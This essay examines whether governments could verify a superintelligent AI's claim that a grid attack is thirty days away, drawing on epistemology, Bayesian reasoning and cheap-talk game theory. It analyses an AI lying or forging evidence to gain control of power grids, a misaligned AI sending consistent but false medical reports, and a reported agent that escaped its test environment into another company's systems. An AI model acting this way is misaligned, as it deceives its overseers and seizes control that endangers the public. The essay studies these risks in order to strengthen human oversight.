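# Whether Humans Can Verify a Superintelligence's Claim That Catastrophe Is Imminent

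## The warning and the gap between the system and its listeners

An AI system far more capable than any person might warn of a disaster that nobody else can foresee. Whether its listeners could verify the warning is a question for AI safety research and for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and the grounds for belief. Suppose such a system tells a group of governments that a hidden attack will disable several national power grids within thirty days. It asks for authority to isolate the grids by cutting the power lines and data links that connect them to one another and to outside networks. The engineers who run the grids have checked them and found nothing wrong.

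*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. A system that met this definition would therefore be better than people at persuasion as well as engineering. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, even though they can do things that no individual can.

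A threat claim is an AI system's report that a named catastrophe will happen soon unless somebody acts. Verifying the claim means obtaining grounds for accepting it that do not rest only on the system's word. It need not involve knowing how the system reached its conclusion. People already trust much of what AI systems tell them about facts, and *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) attributes this to their ability to compare the answers with the world. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or supporting argument, without seeing the system's internal state. The plainest way to check the grid warning against the world is to wait until day thirty, which is too late for the result to be useful.

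### Three gaps

The claimant may have data that the engineers lack, such as traffic records from thousands of substations in countries that do not share them. It may draw inferences that the engineers cannot follow. It may also sort the data using concepts that they do not have. The first two gaps also exist between people. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes the philosopher Grundmann, who traces the superiority of experts to two independent factors, the evidence available to them and their competence in reasoning.

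Handing over the records closes the data gap if people have time to read them. The inference gap is harder to judge because opacity and incomprehensibility look alike from outside. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines opacity as lacking the tools or permission to see the reasoning, and incomprehensibility as being unable to follow it even when all of it is visible. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept the workings secret, but they were simple enough for anyone to understand. Better tools or a court order can remove opacity but not incomprehensibility. Even when reasoning is incomprehensible as a whole, a person can sometimes confirm a single step of an argument they could never have found.

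*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the set of concepts a machine uses with the set people understand. Some of the machine's concepts that fall outside the human set become clear with effort or a good explanation. The paper uses the term "alien concepts" for those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. On this view, interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI systems, rests on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to what the systems do.

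Chess gives some evidence that people can learn concepts from a system more capable than they are. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts that carried information missing from human games, kept those that another AI program could learn, and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

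The four players were among the strongest in the world, each was compared only with their own earlier score, and the researchers had already discarded the concepts that the other program failed to learn. The study therefore leaves open how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond any person. It also counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar general test, in which a person shows that they understand a machine's concept by predicting how the machine will classify new cases. Engineers who passed such a test on the claimant's concept of an attack in preparation would have learned to classify cases as the claimant does, but they would still have to find out whether the concept identifies real attacks.

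### How the warning can be wrong, and how its listeners can

The claimant may expect no attack and be lying to gain control of the grids for some other purpose. It may have made an honest mistake, such as taking a forgotten maintenance program for a weapon. It may exaggerate a real attack, warning that several national grids will be lost when one region would lose power for an afternoon. Honesty, which means saying what one believes to be true, rules out lies and deliberate exaggerations, but an honest claimant can still fail at truthfulness, which means saying what is actually true.

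The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) points out that a machine's concept of something as ordinary as sentiment differs from the human one. For example, a system might warn that a power grid will be disabled, meaning that its operators will lose remote control. If ministers take this to mean weeks without power, they will be badly misinformed even if the warning is correct.

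A test can succeed without exposing a misunderstanding of this kind. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author states, the artefact somebody runs to test it (a formal proof, a simulation), and the resulting verdict. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict follows from the artefact, but no tool ensures that the artefact matches the claim. Suppose the engineers run the claimant's simulation of the attack and watch the simulated grid collapse. If the simulation omits the protective switches that real grids have, the verdict is correct for the simulated grid but may not hold for a real one.

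The listeners can make two errors of their own. False acceptance is believing a false threat claim, and false rejection is dismissing a true one. In the grid case, false acceptance would give an AI system control over the electricity of several countries because of a nonexistent danger. An isolated grid cannot draw on its neighbours when a power station fails, so the isolation could itself cause blackouts, and hospitals and water pumps would be among the first things at risk. If the claimant lied, it may have issued the warning solely to gain this control, and the governments might not get it back. False rejection would leave the grids connected when the attack came. Several countries would lose power at once, perhaps for long enough that many people would die, and none could help the others. An exaggerated warning fits neither category well, since the attack is real but calls for a smaller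 response.

A government could avoid false rejection by believing every warning, or false acceptance by believing none, but no policy easily avoids both errors. Checking helps, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, each further check against false claims also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Their procedure treats a review that runs out of time as a rejection. The thirty-day limit has the same effect, because governments still deliberating when the attack arrives have in practice rejected the warning.

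### Depending on experts

People already act on claims they cannot check, and philosophers have asked what makes this reasonable. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) considers a layperson who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe some proposition. The layperson may never have done the research, may lack the talent to do it, and may not even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig held that the layperson's belief is still rational, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

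Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson should usually defer to the expert. He argued that asking other experts about the first one only extends the layperson's reliance on experts. But he allowed that a layperson may refuse to defer on the ground that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome, or will not admit a mistake. He thought such suspicions matter less among the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves and will catch a dishonest colleague.

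The comparison with a superintelligence first fails here, because the physicists' readers rely on a community in which somebody could catch the error, while a superintelligence has no human peers. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from Hardwig's account of dependence but require more than authority from AI systems. They also require demonstrated competence, claims that others could show to be false, and intellectually virtuous conduct. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace a person's own reasons. He argues that AI systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that can warn a listener about a human expert. He would count the output as one reason among others and would withhold deference where, for instance, the question lies outside the field in which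 somebody has validated the system. A question about an unprecedented attack may well lie outside that field.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of the layperson's trust as blind. A novice can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that one expert knows more than another. Hardwig's formula already assumes that such reasons exist, and Goldman's contribution is to say where they might come from. He lists five sources:

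- the arguments that the experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

He had in mind a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, but the governments have only one claimant and no equally capable rival to compare it with.

When experts argue, much of what they say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. The concept gap produces statements that the engineers cannot understand, while the data and inference gaps produce statements that they understand but cannot assess. Goldman suggests that novices watch the debate instead. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other cannot, that is inconclusive evidence of greater expertise. A superintelligence would probably have an answer to every objection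 whether or not the attack was real, so winning a debate would confirm its ability, which nobody doubted, but not its warning. People may also read too much into the performance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links AI systems' display of step-by-step reasoning to users' readiness to regard them as superior and defer to them.

Agreement among experts is evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the counterexample of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them carry no more weight than the guru alone. The natural source of a second opinion on a superintelligence's claim is another AI system, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when a checker shares the failure modes of the system it checks, confidence can rise while the errors remain.

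Credentials are less useful. According to Goldman, an authority certifies a candidate who has mastered the methods and facts that the authority considers fundamental. Human examiners can certify an AI system this way only up to the limit of their own knowledge, and the grid warning matters because it depends on knowledge beyond that limit.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. He adds that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to outsiders to win funding. An AI system has no salary to protect, and Lange lists freedom from economic pressure as one attraction of relying on AI. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous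 AI Systems*, sees the same fact as a drawback. A human expert who raises a false alarm can lose a career, and that prospect influences the expert before they speak, whereas the consequences of an AI system's error fall on the people around it.

A system with no personal stake can still do harm. DeBardeleben reports that in July 2026, an AI agent under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for solutions to the test. He interprets the agent as still pursuing the objective it had been given. A system could likewise issue a false warning to complete an assigned task, even if whoever assigned the task didn't foresee that approach. The only thing the governments know about the claimant's interests is that it has asked for control of the grids.

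Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best source of evidence. Some statements that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right must know something, even if the novice never learns what. This method works poorly for threat claims because people act on them. If the governments isolate the grids and no attack follows, the isolation may have prevented an attack, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Rost points out more generally that a system whose advice changes events also changes the evidence others would use to judge it, and adds that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate and shape the measures of its own success.

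Rost also argues that several of these sources fail together once the gap in ability is radical, because each depends on the overseers' capacity to judge performance for themselves. With a smaller gap, one check can hold when another fails. If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor and see whether it has met its inflation target. The argument is conceptual and partly true by definition, since Rost calls a gap radical when the overseers' capacity to judge no longer suffices. It does not establish whether the gap is radical for every question the grid claimant's warning raises. Engineers who cannot follow the claimant's forecast of the attackers' plans may still be able to examine a control unit that it names.

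### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Evidence from any of these sources should raise or lower the governments' confidence by some amount, and three terms from probability theory describe the change. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is:

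posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague comes in with a wet umbrella. If this happens 80% of the time when it is raining and 10% of the time when it is not (because a shower has just passed), the likelihood ratio is 8, the odds become 8 to 4, and the posterior probability of rain is about 67%. If the colleague were equally likely to carry a wet umbrella in either weather, the ratio would be 1 and the umbrella would not be evidence of rain.

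Goldman used the same rule to prove his point about the guru. Let X and Y stand for two experts' believing a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is a product:

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not-H)]

The first bracket is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone. The second bracket compares how often the second expert agrees when the first is right with how often the second agrees when the first is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the bracket is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing, whether the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time or 40%. If ten ministers each believe in the attack because the claimant told them about it, their belief gives an eleventh minister no more reason to believe in it than the claimant's word does.

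## Which parts of a threat claim can be checked

The grid warning is several claims joined together, and a piece of evidence can support one of them while leaving the others untouched. The claimant is asserting at least four things:

- the threat exists, meaning that somebody has the means to disable the grids and intends to use them
- it will strike within thirty days
- nothing already in place will stop it
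- isolating the grids will avert it

Engineers can look for the means of attack in equipment they own. They have to test the existing safeguards to find out whether any would stop the attack. The date is a forecast, so no one can confirm it before it arrives. Measuring the value of isolation requires comparing what happens with it and without it, and the governments will see only one of those outcomes.

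A claimant can be right about some parts of a threat claim and wrong about others, partly because attackers hide different parts of their plans separately. An article in the CIA's archive gives the deception researcher Barton Whaley's list of what a military planner may conceal: the intention to attack, and the time, place, strength and style of the attack. A claimant that correctly detected the intention could still misjudge the strength.

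Confidence in the whole warning is therefore lower than confidence in any one of its parts. Suppose a minister is 80% sure that the threat exists, and 80% sure of each of the other three parts if the earlier ones are true. The minister should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some parts also matter more to the decision than others. If the attack comes two weeks later than predicted, isolating the grids may still be worthwhile. If harmful code is already inside every grid and set to run on a timer, cutting the links between them may achieve nothing, even if the rest of the warning is accurate.

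### Witnesses and observations

Some claims come with a witness, a specific object or fact that proves the claim once people know where to look. Suppose the claimant reports that one model of control unit opens all its circuit breakers when it receives a particular message. Engineers can take a spare unit, disconnect it from everything else, send the message and watch the breakers. If they open, the flaw exists, regardless of the claimant's motives or how it found the flaw. The engineers still wouldn't know whether anyone plans to exploit it, and attackers leave many software flaws unused.

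A witness can be convincing before anyone understands it. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, polynomial functions that meet a certain condition always have a polynomial inverse. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka et al., 2026) describes a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable, that appeared in July 2026. A short calculation confirms it, but the mathematician Terence Tao thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote a separate paper to make sense of it. The engineers are in a similar position with the control unit.

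Other claims can be checked only by making a new observation. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and astronomers had considered explanations including bad data and a fault in the law of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed the motion to an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846 and searched that night. Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they reached one that was missing from the chart, about one degree from the predicted place. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

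*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latent facts, which a person can only infer, from observable ones. The same fact can be latent for one person and observable for another. The paper uses Neptune as an example, which was latent for Galle until he saw it through a telescope. Instruments can also let people observe some of what the claimant has inferred. If the claimant predicts that a named server will contact three substations next Tuesday, engineers can monitor the line to see whether it does.

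Galle's observation in Berlin confirmed that there was a planet near the place Le Verrier had named, but Le Verrier's other figures needed separate checks. He had put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, and had given it more than twice its real mass. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". Krajnović disagrees, because the calculated orbit, though wrong as a whole, was close to the real one during the years that mattered.

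An observer can also have the evidence and miss it. James Challis, who was searching for Neptune from Cambridge, recorded it on 4 and 12 August 1846. He compared the two nights' lists as far as the thirty-ninth star and stopped because he was satisfied that his method worked. Neptune was number 49. Galle, who found the planet, had a better chart and a more precise prediction than Challis. Neither man faced an opponent who could evade the search, as attackers can by switching servers when they learn that engineers are watching one.

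### Finding and checking

The control unit and the planet were both far easier to check than to find. Factoring shows the difference more exactly. Someone who divides 1,022,117 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, will find its two prime factors, 1,009 and 1,013, on the 169th attempt, but anyone given those factors can confirm them with one multiplication. For the product of two fifty-digit primes, the same search would take more than 10<sup>46</sup> divisions, while a computer would do the multiplication almost instantly. Faster ways of factoring exist, but the check is still one multiplication, and it works just as well when the person who supplied the factors is dishonest.

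The claimant might also prove a theorem, for example that in a mathematical model of the grid, losing nine particular substations overloads all the others. Finding the proof could take great ingenuity, but if the claimant writes it in a formal language, a computer program can check every line. A proof that passes establishes the theorem for the model, but the engineers still have to compare the model with the real grid, as they do with the claimant's simulation.

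People who expect to supervise very capable AI systems often rely on work being easier to check than to produce. Auditors catch some frauds with much less effort than it took to commit them. A programmer who would never have found a security flaw can often recognise it once someone points to it, and if the explanation is too hard to follow, the finder can demonstrate the flaw by attacking a test system. Supervisors can also refuse work they do not understand and ask for a clearer version. On this view, they only need to be able to judge the work they accept.

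The opposing argument is that examples like factoring are a biased selection. Factoring belongs to NP, the class of problems whose correct answers have proofs a computer can check quickly, so it is not surprising that its answers are easy to check. Outside NP, checking an answer may be much harder than finding one. For example, anybody can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

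Deception makes checking harder. A dishonest programmer can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while a reviewer has to spread theirs over the whole program, so writing secure software is often easier than confirming that someone else's is secure. Experience may also make reviewers overconfident, because they know about the tricks they caught but not the ones they missed.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specified. Confirming a particular flaw is usually easy, but showing that a system has no flaws is usually hard. The grid warning could require both. If the claimant supplies its own software to carry out the isolation, the engineers have to establish that the software does nothing else, which is much harder than testing the control unit. A claimant that wanted control of the grids could report a real, easily confirmed flaw and supply a remedy that nobody can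 inspect properly. The engineers could reasonably ask for a simpler version of the software, but waiting for it would use up some of the thirty days.

### Dates and intentions

People can check a forecast only by examining the present evidence for it, and military experience suggests that this evidence is better for some parts of a warning than for others. The American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, thought that analysts had a good and sometimes excellent chance of judging whether an enemy was preparing to attack. She was less confident that they could judge whether the preparations were complete, and least confident that they could predict the date. Moving armies and supplies takes weeks and is hard to conceal, but the final orders leave few traces and a commander can easily postpone them.

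Grabo cites Whaley's study of 162 operations with a planned date, of which about 44% started late, 5% started early and 51% started on time. A missed date is therefore weaker evidence against a warning than it seems. Suppose the claimant says the grid will be attacked on day thirty, and the governments put the probability that the threat is real at 50%. They do nothing, and no attack comes that day. If real attacks run late 44% of the time, and no attack comes if the threat is not real, the likelihood ratio is 0.44 and the probability that the threat is real falls to about 31%. The figure is only illustrative, since bad weather was one of the most common causes of delay in Whaley's cases and would not delay a software attack.

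Postponements can ruin the reputation of an accurate source. Hans Oster, a German counterintelligence officer, told the Dutch military attaché nearly every date Hitler set for invading the Netherlands in 1939 and 1940. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack on the West 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real invasion, the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. But a false claimant can also explain each missed deadline as a postponement. This excuse is more credible if the claimant can point to preparations that are still going on.

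The governments might prefer to wait for an unmistakable sign that the attack is about to begin, but they may not agree on what would count as one. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define such a sign. Each officer proposed a definition that the others disputed, and after more than ninety minutes they disagreed more than they had at the start.

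Intentions are hard to check because the people who hold them can lie about them or change them. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) summarises reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, code-named Jericho Wall, at least a year before the attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military dismissed it as unrealistic and aspirational. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst reported that Hamas was training for at least part of the plan. Meanwhile, Hamas members used communication systems that Israel had penetrated to discuss a decision not to renew hostilities, and discussed the real preparations only through couriers and secure landlines.

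The document proved only that somebody had written a plan. It could not establish that Hamas would carry the plan out, although the training made this more likely. The claimant could likewise produce a genuine plan for attacking the grids, and the governments would still have to judge whether whoever wrote it meant to carry it out. Even if they judged correctly, that intention could change before day thirty.

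### Safeguards and other remedies

The Israeli mistake also involved a different part of the warning. Wirtz argues that officials did not dispute that Hamas was planning and training. They assessed the plan as if Hamas would face an alert army, which they rightly thought it could not defeat, and so concluded that existing defenses would stop the attack. But the attack came on a holiday, when the units guarding the border were at half strength and had received no alert. Grid operators could make the same error if they tested their safeguards while fully staffed and the attack came on a public holiday.

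"Nothing already in place will stop it" is a universal negative, a claim that no member of some set has a given property. One counterexample refutes it. If the engineers find that a filter on every control unit blocks the dangerous message, that method of attack fails. Confirming a universal negative requires ruling out every candidate, which is practical when the set is small and fully known. To show that 1,009 is prime, it is enough to try dividing it by the eleven primes up to 31, because two factors larger than 31 would multiply to more than 1,009. The engineers can test each protective device on their list against the named flaw, but they may overlook combinations of devices or an operator who would notice the trouble and intervene.

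The claimant may add that no other remedy will work. The governments cannot confirm this by checking every possible remedy, because nobody has a complete list. The engineers' failure to think of an alternative is also weak evidence, since the claimant is valuable precisely because it sees things they miss. But the governments can try to refute the claim by finding an alternative. If they can replace the faulty software in every control unit within two weeks, they can stop that attack without giving the claimant control over the grids. A search for alternatives is therefore worth starting at once, even though it could never prove that there are none. Similarly, a single example can prove that a threat exists, but cannot prove that no others remain.

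The engineers can partly test whether isolation will work. They can disconnect one small grid for an hour and see whether the power stays on. They can also search its control units for harmful code already installed, which isolation would not remove. A successful trial would show that the grid can run alone in ordinary conditions, but it would reveal little about how the attackers would respond if they saw the links going down.

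### When the disaster does not happen

If the governments isolate the grids and the thirty days pass without an attack, the warning could still have been either true or false. The more effective the isolation, the less the governments learn from the quiet month. Suppose a real attack would certainly have come within the month, and isolation stops 95% of such attacks. The quiet month then has a probability of 95% if the warning was true and 100% if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the quiet month is only very weak evidence against the warning. If isolation stopped only 10% of attacks, the ratio would be 0.10, and the quiet month would be substantial evidence against the warning.

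Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that analysts can rarely prove that their warning averted a disaster, and that an event which does not happen attracts little attention. People may then decide that the precautions were unnecessary, as some did after the year 2000 problem. Programs that stored years as two digits could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers corrected a great many of these programs in advance, and comparatively little went wrong on the day. Conversely, a claimant that made up the grid attack could take credit for preventing it, and governments that believed this would trust its next warning more.

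Evidence of the danger can survive the precautions if the threat involved something that can still be examined, or left a record. Anyone who doubted the year 2000 problem could set the clock forward on an uncorrected program and see what happened. Engineers can keep a faulty control unit and test it after the thirty days as easily as before. They can also record attempts to use the severed links, and investigators may later seize the attackers' computers. It would help if the claimant stated before the isolation what traces a thwarted attack should leave, so that it could not choose them afterwards. But if the threat was mainly an intention, and the attackers gave up when they saw the grids disconnect, there may be no evidence to find.

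### The speaker and the claim

After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier turned to Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with calculation. He again proposed an unseen body, either a planet or a belt of smaller objects close to the Sun. In 1859 an amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet, and the press named it Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed the sighting, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by correcting the theory of gravity. Anyone who had judged Le Verrier's claim by his success with Neptune, his use of the same kind of reasoning and his apparent honesty would have believed in Vulcan.

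Checking the speaker means asking whether the source is competent, honest and free of a motive to mislead. Galle instead checked the claim, by looking at the sky. The liar with the correct factors shows that a dishonest source can make a true claim. An honest source can also be wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system did not know about the fault, it could honestly report a calm day during a gale.

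When the governments can check the claim itself, doing so is safer than trusting the speaker, because the result depends less on what the speaker wants. They can check what it says about the control unit, most of their own safeguards and some effects of isolation. They have to rely much more on what they know about the speaker when judging the attackers' intentions, the date and the absence of any other remedy. They can learn about the speaker from its track record and an inspection of its internal workings, and they can test the claim by demanding evidence or a step-by-step proof. Other AI systems can help with either task, by vouching for the speaker or by examining the control unit themselves.

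## What a warning is worth when nothing supports it

Before the engineers have tested anything, the governments have only the claimant's word. Its value depends on how often a system like this one would issue such a warning when an attack was coming, and how often when none was. Nobody has measured these rates, so the following figures are assumptions:

- in any given month, the probability that such a threat exists is 1 in 10,000
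- if the threat exists, the claimant warns of it 95% of the time, whether or not it is sincere
- if there is no threat, a sincere claimant raises a false alarm in 1 month in 1,000
- there is a 1% chance that the claimant is a deceiver, which would issue a false warning in 5% of the months without a threat

Imagine a million such months, each with its own claimant. A threat exists in 100 of them, and the claimants warn of it in 95. In the other 999,900 months, sincere claimants raise about 990 false alarms and deceivers issue about 500 false warnings. That makes 1,585 warnings, of which 95 are true, or about 6%. The odds rule gives the same answer:

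P(warning | no threat) = (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.00149

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.00149 ≈ 638

posterior odds = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 638 ≈ 0.064, a probability of about 6%

The warning is strong evidence, since it makes the threat about 600 times more probable, raising its probability to 6%. The warning is still much more likely to be false than true because the threat was so improbable to begin with. The 6% applies only to whether the threat exists, not to whether the date or the proposed remedy is right. Even so, a 6% chance may justify some precautions, depending on their drawbacks.

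The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the same effect in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. Somebody draws one ball, and a witness who lies one time in ten reports that it is white. The probability that the report is true is 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%, even though the witness is usually honest.

The warning should also make the governments more suspicious of the claimant. Deceivers issued about 501 of the 1,585 warnings (500 false and one true), so the chance that this claimant is a deceiver has risen from 1% to about 32%. The increase is this large because a deceiver issues false warnings fifty times as often as a sincere claimant does.

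### Evidence that a deceiver could also supply

Suppose the claimant now hands over traffic records, intercepted messages and a detailed reconstruction of the attackers' plan. This evidence is forgeable, meaning that a deceptive claimant could produce it even if the claim were false. Suppose also that it is as good as forgeable evidence can be. It is always available when the threat is real, and an honest but mistaken claimant would discover its error while assembling it. For example, it would learn that the supposed weapon was a forgotten maintenance program.

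The evidence therefore eliminates all 990 honest false alarms but none of the 500 lies, because a deceiver can fabricate the same records. Of the 595 warnings that remain, 95 are true, so the posterior is about 16%, and the chance that the claimant is a deceiver has risen to about 84%. More evidence of this kind cannot raise the posterior further, since there are no honest mistakes left to rule out. However thorough the evidence looks, its likelihood ratio is only about 3, because about a third of the false warnings came from deceivers.

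Forgeable evidence can make the warning less credible. If real attacks left such complete traces only 20% of the time, while deceivers always fabricated them, 19 true warnings would come with these traces, compared with 500 lies. The probability that the warning is true would fall to about 4%, lower than before the claimant supplied any evidence.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar limit in police identity parades. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the parade is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from a 50% probability of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. After the first few, each further identification is mainly evidence that the parade is biased,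 and the probability of guilt falls back towards 50%.

Comparing the claimant's evidence with established facts may not expose a forgery. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example in which doctors know that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A new test divides the patients into a group of 60% and a group of 40%. The smaller group contains exactly the patients who need the treatment, but a misaligned AI system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and none of the smaller group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctors know, and they treat the larger group instead of the smaller one.

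Even a successful test of the faulty control unit would not prove that an attack is coming, because a deceiver could point to a real flaw that nobody plans to exploit. To raise the probability of an attack to 95%, the governments would need evidence that a deceiver could produce in only 1 case in 100, which would leave 5 lies alongside the 95 true warnings.

### Changing the assumptions

The 6% and 16% figures depend much more on some assumptions than on others. The table varies the prior and the chance of deception, and keeps the false alarm rate, the detection rate and the deceiver's 5% rate fixed.

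| Prior for the month | Chance that the claimant is a deceiver | Posterior after a bare warning | Posterior after the best forgeable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 39% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 8.7% | 100% |

For a warning with no supporting evidence, ruling out deception raises the probability that the threat is real only from 6% to 8.7%, because most false warnings are honest mistakes. Once evidence has eliminated those mistakes, making deception ten times less likely has the same effect as making the prior probability of the threat ten times higher. The detection rate hardly matters, since a claimant that never missed a real threat would raise the 6% only to 6.3%.

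### Cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender can send without expense or penalty and the receiver cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want somewhat different things. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

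Suppose the claimant knows what share of the grid the danger justifies isolating, while the governments initially consider every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The governments want to isolate that share, but the claimant wants them to isolate an additional 0.12 of the grid. If they believed its number, it would add 0.12 to the true share. If they then subtracted 0.12, it would add more, so exact numbers cannot remain believable.

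A less precise message can be credible. Suppose the claimant reports only whether the right share to isolate is below or above 0.26. The governments then isolate the share in the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 if the report is "below" and 0.63 if it is "above". When the right share is exactly 0.26, the claimant wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the smaller response when the right share is below 0.26 and the larger one when it is above, so it never gains by lying.

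Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the formula for the largest number of ranges that a sender with bias *b* can credibly distinguish in this example, rounded up to a whole number:

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)

A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges and a bias of 0.12 allows two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one range, so the message conveys no information.

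The grid warning gives the governments only two options, handing over control or refusing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that if a sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, the sender's message conveys no information in any equilibrium. A claimant that wanted control of the grids above everything else would issue the warning whether or not an attack was coming, so the warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The deceiver in the numerical example lies in only 5% of the months without a threat, perhaps to avoid suspicion. If it warned every month, the posterior after a bare warning would be 0.9% instead of 6%.

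Even such a claimant could help the governments compare two risks. Wolitzky describes a seller who earns the same from either of two products and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Similarly, if the claimant valued control of two grids equally, the governments might learn from it which was in more danger, though they would still have no reason to believe that either was in danger at all.

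Now suppose the claimant asks for nothing and recommends that the engineers isolate the grids themselves. If it wants to prevent blackouts as much as the governments do, there is an equilibrium in which it tells them everything it knows. If it doesn't care about the outcome, it neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. Wolitzky doubts that informative messages from an indifferent sender are robust, since a slight preference for one response could determine what it says. Even with shared interests, there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make its messages informative. Governments that dismissed every warning could end up in that equilibrium.

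The request for control is therefore evidence about the claimant. If the lack of such a request reduced the chance of deception from 1% to 0.1%, forgeable evidence could raise the probability that the warning is true to 66% instead of 16%. But the governments would have to be sure that the claimant gained nothing, since it might benefit from the isolation itself, for example if separate grids were easier to attack.

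Laplace showed how much a witness's hidden interest can reduce the credibility of his report. A witness who lies one time in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that he is right is 90%. If he has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 7.5%.

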